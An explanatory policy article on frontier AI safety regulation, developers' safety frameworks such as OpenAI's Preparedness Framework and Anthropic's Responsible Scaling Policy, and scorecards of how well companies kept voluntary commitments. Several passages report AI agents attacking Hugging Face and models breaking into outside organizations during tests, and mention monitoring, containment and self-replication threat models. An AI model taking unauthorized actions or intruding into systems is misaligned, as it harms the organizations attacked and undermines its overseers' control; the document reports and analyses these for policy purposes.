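# Will governments require AI safety testing and transparency, and how do developers' voluntary commitments fit?

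## What do testing and transparency rules cover, and what makes a commitment voluntary?

Frontier AI regulation deals with the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. These frontier developers run tests, called model evaluations, to find out what a model can do or tends to do, for example whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack by itself. The leading developers have also published safety frameworks, which state the severe risks a company tests for, the thresholds at which it acts and what it then does. Since 2023 governments have been working out how much of this to require and how much to leave to the companies.

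As of early December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed binding rules for the most capable AI models, but the US federal government has not. In a late November survey, *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, the lawyer Tam described federal measures as voluntary and said several bipartisan bills in Congress had not yet become law.

### Four duties inside the word "testing"

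When a politician promises to "require testing", the promise could refer to any of four duties, and they cost a developer very different amounts.

The lightest testing rule requires only that a developer run evaluations, which its own staff can choose and carry out. The EU's AI Act contains a duty of this sort, which a developer may meet with internal or external testers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

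A stricter rule requires developers to let outsiders run the tests. The outsiders may be an independent organization, whose work is called a third-party evaluation, or a government body with access to the model before its release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing an earlier safety bill, argued that outsiders have an independence that a company's own team lacks. It added that the public needs to know how much time and access the testers had, and whether the developer paid them. CSIS found that both the California and New York bills at one point required outside evaluators, but the requirement was dropped from both before they were signed.

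An auditor checks whether a developer followed its framework or the law, and can do this without examining the model itself. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

Rules may also require a developer to act on test results by adding safeguards, limiting who can use the model, delaying its release or switching it off. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found no such provision in the newer state bills.

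All of this leaves the decision to release a model with the company, whereas a requirement to get permission first would give that decision to the government. OpenAI openly favored licenses for powerful models in 2023, but American policy has since moved away from them. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), states that its section on frontier models may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

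### Four transparency duties

Transparency splits up in a similar way, and here it also matters who gets to see the information.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish both a safety framework, which describes what the company intends to do, and results for each model, which describe what it found. According to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a report by the day it releases a new model, with summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The company may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why. In 2024, before the law passed, 14 major developers scored an average of 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about what they did to reduce them, according to an index cited in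 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

Incident reporting covers what goes wrong later. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone's life is in imminent danger. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The public gets a yearly anonymized summary, so the reports mostly inform the government.

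Whistleblower protections are meant to bring out information that a company would rather not disclose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that many existing protections apply only to employees who report a breach of the law. An employee who sees a company release a model in violation of its own safety policy may have no illegal act to report, unless a statute requires the company to follow that policy.

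Some scholars worry that disclosure becomes a substitute for safety, a problem they call "transparency washing". Supporters of the California approach reply that publication is only part of it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 a year after its passage, describes a system in which companies are trusted to design their own precautions and government bodies have the power to check their claims. The study also says that California still needs to strengthen the organizations that would carry out the evaluations.

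### Six degrees of bindingness

A voluntary commitment is a promise whose breach carries no legal penalty of its own. A binding rule is a duty in law that an authority or a court can enforce. Real arrangements often sit somewhere between a bare promise and a strict command, and it helps to line them up from loosest to tightest:

1. A pledge: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024.
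2. A pledge backed by government pressure: early access to models under the June 2026 order, which followed open talk in the White House of a required review.
3. An optional code that serves to show compliance with a law: the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.
4. A duty to publish and follow one's own framework: California's SB 53.
5. A duty to meet an outside standard: the US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products, whoever makes them.
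6. A license: the registration of a pesticide, for which regulators examine toxicity studies.

Suppose a large developer called Larkfield has just trained a new model. In Larkfield's own evaluation, the model carried out a complete break-in on a replica of a hospital network without human help. Under Larkfield's safety framework, a model this capable stays inside the company until new safeguards pass a second round of tests. Those tests will take two months, and a rival plans to release a similar model next week.

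If Larkfield has made only a voluntary pledge, it has no legal duty to act on the result. It can release the model immediately, though it would face bad press and angry employees. Ordinary law still applies, so Larkfield could be penalized for falsely telling customers that the model had passed, but not for breaking its pledge.

Under the June order, Larkfield can offer federal agencies access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. It can also legally decline, or it can give the agencies access, hear their concerns and still release the model on schedule. But a company that sells software to the government, or needs its goodwill on exports, will think hard before declining.

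An optional code offers one way to show compliance with a binding law. Larkfield must evaluate the model and reduce the risk whether or not it signs the EU's code. If it signs, it follows the code's steps, which include bringing in an outside evaluator unless the model closely resembles one already known to be safe or Larkfield can't find anyone qualified. If it doesn't sign, it has to persuade the regulator in some other way that it has met its obligations.

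A law like California's makes Larkfield's written commitment to a second round of tests enforceable. SB 53 tells large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so Larkfield has to wait out the two months. At release it must publish a summary of the hospital result. Violations can cost up to $1 million each, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Larkfield can still rewrite the framework to drop the second round, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The rival can go ahead next week if its framework never mentioned a second round.

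An outside standard removes that option. Someone other than Larkfield sets the test and the pass mark, for example that no model on sale may complete such an attack unaided, and the rival must meet the same mark. Larkfield must fix the model or keep it off the market. It still decides when the model has passed, and the authorities take action against it later if it was wrong.

If a license is required, Larkfield can't make even this judgment itself. It must send its results to a regulator and wait for an answer, even if the evaluation found nothing alarming.

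California, New York and Illinois are all at the fourth degree, where the duty is binding but the company writes most of its content, as it would for a voluntary promise. The California legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The weakness of letting companies write their own frameworks is that a cautious framework binds its author more tightly than a vague one does.

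### How a law decides who is covered

Legislators want to regulate only the handful of companies at the frontier. They identify these companies mainly by training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The three American states use a threshold ten times higher, 10^26, which comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

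Compute is a practical stand-in for capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, that there are fairly authoritative ways to measure it, and that data center operators might be able to confirm it. Test scores are available only once the model exists, and evidence of harm comes later still. Outside confirmation of compute figures is so far theoretical. Ansari, in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

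The threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 operations when the Biden administration picked that number. A capable model can also stay below the threshold. Training methods improve, so the same ability takes fewer operations each year. A developer can distill a big model into a small one that keeps much of its behavior. Newer models also do much of their computing after training, while working on an answer. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one go, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts and reasons at length. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but if they are roughly right, the second model falls below both the European and American thresholds.

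Fixed compute thresholds also cover too many models as time passes. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Maldonado cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of these models will presumably be far behind the frontier of their time.

Revenue serves as a second filter. California reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller ones must still provide a basic report on each model and report incidents. The threshold spares companies that can't afford a compliance department, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A start-up with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell would avoid the heaviest duties. *The California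 Report on Frontier AI Policy* warned against general company-size thresholds because small companies, such as China's DeepSeek, can build hugely influential models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) took nearly the opposite view. It proposed regulating large developers as businesses, the way American law treats banks and insurers, because rules aimed at particular models may miss the most distinctive risks.

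Some rules partly address the problems with compute thresholds. The EU can designate a model below its threshold, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model shouldn't be designated. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The June 2026 order drops compute altogether and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count, using a classified test of their hacking ability. That test measures the danger much more directly, but outsiders can't see where the threshold is. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests using compute, if at all, as an easy first screen for developers who deserve a closer look, which seems to be about the most it can be relied on to do.

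### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

CSIS gives most of the dates up to June 2026.

- July 2023: The Biden administration secures voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies.
- October 2023: Biden's executive order requires developers to report on models above 10^26 operations.
- November 2023: Governments sign the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in the UK.
- May 2024: Companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
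- June 2024: The EU enacts the AI Act.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- January 20, 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order, as PPC Land reported.
- June 2025: California's expert group publishes its report on frontier AI policy.
- July 2025: The EU publishes its Code of Practice.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act; a Trump order sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws.
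- January 1, 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- March 2026: The White House asks Congress for a light federal law that overrides state AI laws.
- April 2026: Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos, a model with a reported ability to find thousands of software flaws.
- June 2, 2026: Trump's order creates a voluntary framework for government access to models before release.
- July 6, 2026: Illinois enacts its law, with yearly independent audits from 2028.
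- September 29, 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement.
- December 2026: Federal bills remain pending; the New York and Illinois laws are due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

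## What have frontier developers promised?

Frontier developers made joint promises at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, and each company has made further promises in its own safety framework. The joint promises are short and general, and almost all the specifics about tests, thresholds and stopping are in the companies' frameworks.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to voluntary commitments with the Biden White House. They promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, for risks such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without its maker's controls. The commitments also covered reporting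 flaws, publishing what models can and can't do, and marking AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September. The companies said the commitments would stand until regulation covering much the same issues took effect.

The companies promised to test their models, but they didn't promise to hold one back if the results were bad. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed in Seoul in May 2024, addressed that gap. The signatories included most of the White House group, along with xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it couldn't keep below those thresholds.

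Under the Seoul commitments, each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether its models have stayed below them. CSIS put the commitments among the lightest of the rules it compared, and suggested that this probably reflected weeks of negotiation with the companies. Four more companies have signed since. By December 2025, twelve developers had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the nonprofit that first proposed such documents.

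### The parts of a safety framework, and how OpenAI applied them to GPT-6 Astra

A safety framework is mostly a set of if-then promises. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a useful example to examine because a model reached the framework's highest level for the first time in September 2026.

The framework starts with a list of risks. In version 2, from 2025, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each risk, its staff write a threat model, which describes how an AI system could plausibly lead to severe harm. Google DeepMind also tracks harmful manipulation, which OpenAI doesn't, so a model that was very good at swaying voters could trigger DeepMind's framework but not OpenAI's.

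Each risk then gets capability thresholds. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical one creates a new kind of danger without a ready precedent. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do the whole engineering job itself when connected to the right equipment. The fixed date is useful because OpenAI can't excuse a new model by pointing out that another recent chatbot gives novices the same help.

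To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company runs evaluations. These have to bring out everything the model can do, since an attacker would try to, which is hard to do. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, based on a few days of internal tests and the views of experts. After more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), on September 1, that Astra met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

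The result determines which safeguards the company must have. For a High model, OpenAI requires strong protections before release and security controls during development. A Critical model needs further protections during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because someone could steal it or misuse it inside the company, or it could take harmful actions by itself. By the time of the Astra tests, harmful actions by the model itself were a practical worry. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, linked the company's work on monitoring and containment to Astra and to the recent incident in which OpenAI's own AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face.

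The 2025 framework was much vaguer about Critical models than about High ones. For High models, OpenAI listed six groups of security practices, such as access management and secure software development. For Critical models, it called for additional safeguards and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the measures OpenAI took for Astra included stricter isolation, monitoring, and encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training).

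Developers then decide whether to proceed or stop. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after rating it Critical. Its framework sets stricter requirements for releasing a Critical model, but allows release once the company judges that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI restricted access to the model's most powerful cyber tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In the broadly available version, automatic safeguards watch for cyber misuse and for actions the model isn't authorized to take. A person using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may have to review a flagged action. If another company's software is running the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.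 It accepted this commercial cost even though no American law specified how to restrict a model like this.

A framework also has to specify who makes these judgments. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models and advises on safeguards, and leadership makes the final decision. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include some form of internal or external accountability.

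Finally, all twelve have a revision clause. Developers need one because tests go out of date and nobody in 2023 could have written a good list of safeguards for the models of 2026. But the clause also lets a company weaken a promise just as keeping it becomes burdensome.

### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has the longest public record of revisions. It published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic could train a level 3 model only with security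 that made theft by criminal hackers unlikely, and could deploy it only after leading experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to safeguard them. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in the idea, called this "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's policy. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

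The testing schedule was meant to make any pause happen before a model became dangerous. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training compute that also counts improvements in method, and at least every three months. It aimed to set its warning signs at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that fell just short of a warning sign at one test would then still be below the dangerous level at the next.

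Anthropic's 2023 policy almost entirely ruled out competition as a reason to loosen its rules. The company said it might loosen them in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward a global catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments. In a footnote about the more ordinary case of reckless rival companies, it wrote that the danger posed by their models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose the same risk.

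The next few versions gradually relaxed this policy. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold, and extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May 2025 it switched on its level 3 safeguards, with level 4 still largely undefined. That month it also removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that level 3 security had to stop. It argued that the few employees capable of such a theft didn't much affect the risk.

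Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the promise to pause. If the company couldn't secure a dangerous model, it would stop training others as capable or more so, and in the worst case it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. But by then another footnote had reversed the position on rivals. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and so put the world at serious risk. The policy's reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. If it did lower its requirements, it would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

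Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, moved this thinking from a footnote to the center of the policy. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it states that it can't commit to the second list alone. The version dated July 8, 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains promises to delay a model in two situations:

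- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. It will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.

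Suppose Anthropic is about to finish a highly capable model whose weights it can't protect, and a careless competitor is two months behind. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause. Under version 2.2, it might have lowered the required safeguards instead. Under the current policy, neither promise applies, because the first requires a longer lead and the second requires a more careful competitor. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing anyway, and it may well do so, but it hasn't promised to.

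The bar for "highly capable" is also very high. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. A model could cross Anthropic's separate threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons without triggering either promise to delay. The company still promises to apply its existing level 3 protections, or better ones, to such a model.

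In return, the public gets considerably more information. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, including its reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks. If the report relies heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must both approve it. At least 200 employees see an unredacted copy. An independent review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, or when the Trust asks for one.

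Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds were much blurrier than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Better studies took so long that stronger models were released before they finished. Second, the US government had lost interest in safety rules, though Anthropic had hoped governments would be coordinating the hardest safeguards by then. Third, some of those safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited research by the think tank RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

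These reasons rest on Anthropic's argument that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier.

Critics see the change as a broken promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that the change "from an unconditional to a conditional policy is of course massive". The commenter argued that if the commitment had always depended on other companies, Anthropic could have said so at the start.

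The critic is right about the wording. Apart from the emergency exception, the 2023 policy read as a promise that held whatever competitors did, and Anthropic itself presented the pause as the policy's main feature. The company had already considered a version of its argument about competitors in 2023 and rejected it. Its argument about impossible safeguards is stronger. A company that promises protection it can't build alone will eventually have to pause, break the promise or change it, and changing it openly is better than quietly weakening the definition of the safeguards. But the original policy was meant to make the company pause in exactly that situation.

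Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February 2026. One revision lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Another makes it clearer that the company can pause even when it isn't required to. Two of the four adjusted the definition of automated AI research, which determines when a model counts as highly capable. Under the July text, the threshold for accelerated progress isn't met if AI tools do a huge share of the work but the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic says this threshold has been difficult to put into practice, which is a problem because a commitment depends on it.

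The company calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and meets state and EU requirements partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. California therefore may not be able to enforce everything in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large developers' frameworks have the same components, but the contents differ. The table follows METR's comparison as of December 2025. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

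| Developer | Severe risks covered | How it sets its thresholds | Condition for halting deployment | Condition for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | The minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Cyber, chemical and biological | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Yes | Yes |
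| Microsoft | CBRN, cyber, advanced autonomy | Descriptions of low, medium, high and critical risk | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | Mainly numerical scores on tests | Yes | None listed |

xAI's scores have the advantage that an outsider can see whether a model passed. The weakness is the one Anthropic ran into with biology, where a test that is quick to run may not settle whether the model is dangerous in practice. xAI also describes its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize", which is hardly a promise. Microsoft's verbal descriptions can take in more kinds of evidence, but they leave more to the judgment of the people applying them. For instance, they must decide whether a model gives a biologist "some assistance" (medium risk) or "meaningful uplift" (high).

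Google DeepMind has the most developed procedure for deciding whether to release a model. Once a model reaches a threshold, staff write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. DeepMind releases the model only after an internal body accepts the case. If a model can speed up AI research, DeepMind conducts the same review before using it on a large scale internally. This is sensible because a system that automates research could do most of its harm before any customer uses it.

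Meta makes the bluntest promise to stop. It says it will halt development if a model reaches Meta's critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk. While a model is at that level, Meta would limit access to a small number of experts and guard against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Because of the commercial condition, Meta might not have to adopt a safeguard that is feasible but very expensive.

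Microsoft, like OpenAI, gives the most detail about its second-highest risk level. It lists the protections a high-risk model needs, such as encrypted weights and attack drills with outside testers. For critical models, it promises the strongest security but says this needs more work and investment, and it gives only examples of what the protections would likely include. Anthropic left its level 4 undefined, so all three developers have made their clearest promises about dangers they already knew how to handle.

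### Promises that depend on competitors

Several developers have also reserved the right to do less if a competitor does less, though they go about it in different ways.

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and conclude that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind applies a similar idea to its hardest requirement. It recommends one of the highest levels of security for models that can automate AI research, and adds that the frontier AI field as a whole must adopt it.

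Meta's use of the word "uniquely" can have a similar effect without a separate clause. If attackers could already carry out a plan with another developer's model, Meta could argue that its model doesn't uniquely enable that plan. This argument becomes easier to make as the models on the market become more dangerous.

The argument for these clauses is that one company's safeguard does little good if attackers can get the same help from another company, while the company that keeps it bears the whole burden. But if each developer can point to a weaker one, standards could fall toward those of the least careful developer. OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the competitor slows this decline, though the competitor may have a similar clause.

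Companies usually don't know what their rivals are doing, so it also matters how their commitments handle that uncertainty. Under OpenAI's clause, the company must keep its safeguards in place until it confirms a rival's failure. Anthropic's current promises, by contrast, bind it only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell.

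## Have developers kept their promises?

Frontier developers have kept their promises to publish documents more often than their promises to secure their models or share information with governments. The leading companies have also rewritten their promises to stop. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own publications, so a broken promise can stay hidden until the company, a journalist or a victim reports it.

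### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 15 companies that made the commitments in 2023, plus Apple, which joined in July 2024. Using the commitments' own wording, they divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if documents it had published by December 31, 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

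Two researchers independently answered all 480 questions (30 for each of 16 companies) and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments, such as a promise to protect children. Meta earned the point for that promise by working with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

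The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The averages for the eight commitments varied just as widely:

| Commitment | Average score | Behind the average |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies that don't generate audio or images got the points anyway; the eight that do averaged 84% |
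| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 reported what their models can do, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Two companies showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Share information | 53% | Two companies showed that they share non-public information with the government |
| Have internal and outside testers attack the models | 35% | Two companies covered every risk named in the commitment |
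| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helps citizens understand the technology |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

The last row has two figures because Wang and colleagues gave Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another. Protecting weights comes last with either figure.

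All 16 companies publicly reported what their models can do, but most did not publish safety evaluations. This fits their commercial interests, since information about capabilities is more useful for selling a model than safety evaluations are.

The low score for protecting weights is harder to interpret. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security could still get one. Companies have good reason to keep their defenses secret, and only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. But they can disclose some security measures without helping thieves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to meet two of the three parts of the commitment on protecting weights.

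It's also unclear whether the promises changed what companies did. A company that would have marked its AI images anyway gets the same points as one that started because of its promise. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

### Safety frameworks promised in Seoul

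The promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is easier to check, because it had a deadline and anyone can see whether the document exists. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the 16 original signatories that month. Ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

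Some companies caught up. By December 2025, METR listed published frameworks from ten of the original 16 signatories and two of the four companies that signed later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) named six signatories that still had none: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute. The other two had produced more limited documents. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM summarized its existing AI governance and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* still recommended that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, publish full frameworks.

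A company can also publish a framework that promises very little. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The criteria were deliberately demanding, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best provision for each criterion from its peers would have scored 51%.

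These percentages measure how much a company has promised, not whether it has kept its promises. The two are connected because a vague promise is hard to break. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and if a company sets no limit, nobody can show that it exceeded one. Most frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. The ranking itself has two limitations. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, and the researchers scored the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded its 2026 rewrite.

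xAI broke a firmer promise in 2025. It had committed to share evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model in July without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for hacking ability in xAI's draft framework. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. Anyone who checked Grok 4 against the final version alone would have missed this.

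### Whether the scorecards measure safety

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, takes a broader approach. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators, including test results, whistleblower protections, safety incidents and military work. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

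Some of the indicators have little to do with how a company handles its models. One records whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and another records whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company's grade therefore depends partly on its policy views.

A more serious objection is that all these scorecards measure disclosure rather than safety, as their makers largely concede. The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and must assume that their official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues warn that their scores may underrate a careful company that publishes little and overrate a careless one that writes well. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades do not certify how safely individual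 models perform.

There are two replies. First, disclosure was itself one of the promises, so a company that publishes no safety evaluations has broken that promise. Second, the scorecards by Wang and colleagues, SaferAI and the institute use different methods but all rank Anthropic and OpenAI as the top two, which suggests a real difference between companies. But all three scorecards rely heavily on public documents, so the difference may just be that these two companies document their work better.

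Events in 2026 make it hard to treat the rankings as a measure of safety. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into outside organizations during tests. The two companies may be no more dangerous than other developers. They have some of the most capable models, they test hacking ability extensively, and they told the public about the break-ins. A company that has reported no incident may have had none, or it may not have looked. Readers can't tell which from the scorecards, and the institute's latest grades use evidence only up to June 3, before the break-ins became public.

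### Models held back and training paused

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Yet in the same year, two of the four held models back or stopped training them.

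Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser. It could also write working attacks on them without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run.

In keeping Mythos off general sale, Anthropic seems to have gone beyond its current promises to delay a model, which hacking ability doesn't trigger. Outsiders could easily see that the model wasn't on general sale, but they relied mostly on Anthropic for the reasons. The company also had a commercial interest in caution. If criminals had used Mythos to attack a bank, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and probably new regulation. Withholding a model as too dangerous to sell freely also advertises its capabilities.

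Anthropic then released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, in June. Within days, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on June 30 and Anthropic restored access the next day. It also describes a government decision to restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Later limited releases are weaker evidence of voluntary restraint, because the government had shown that it might intervene if a company didn't limit a release itself.

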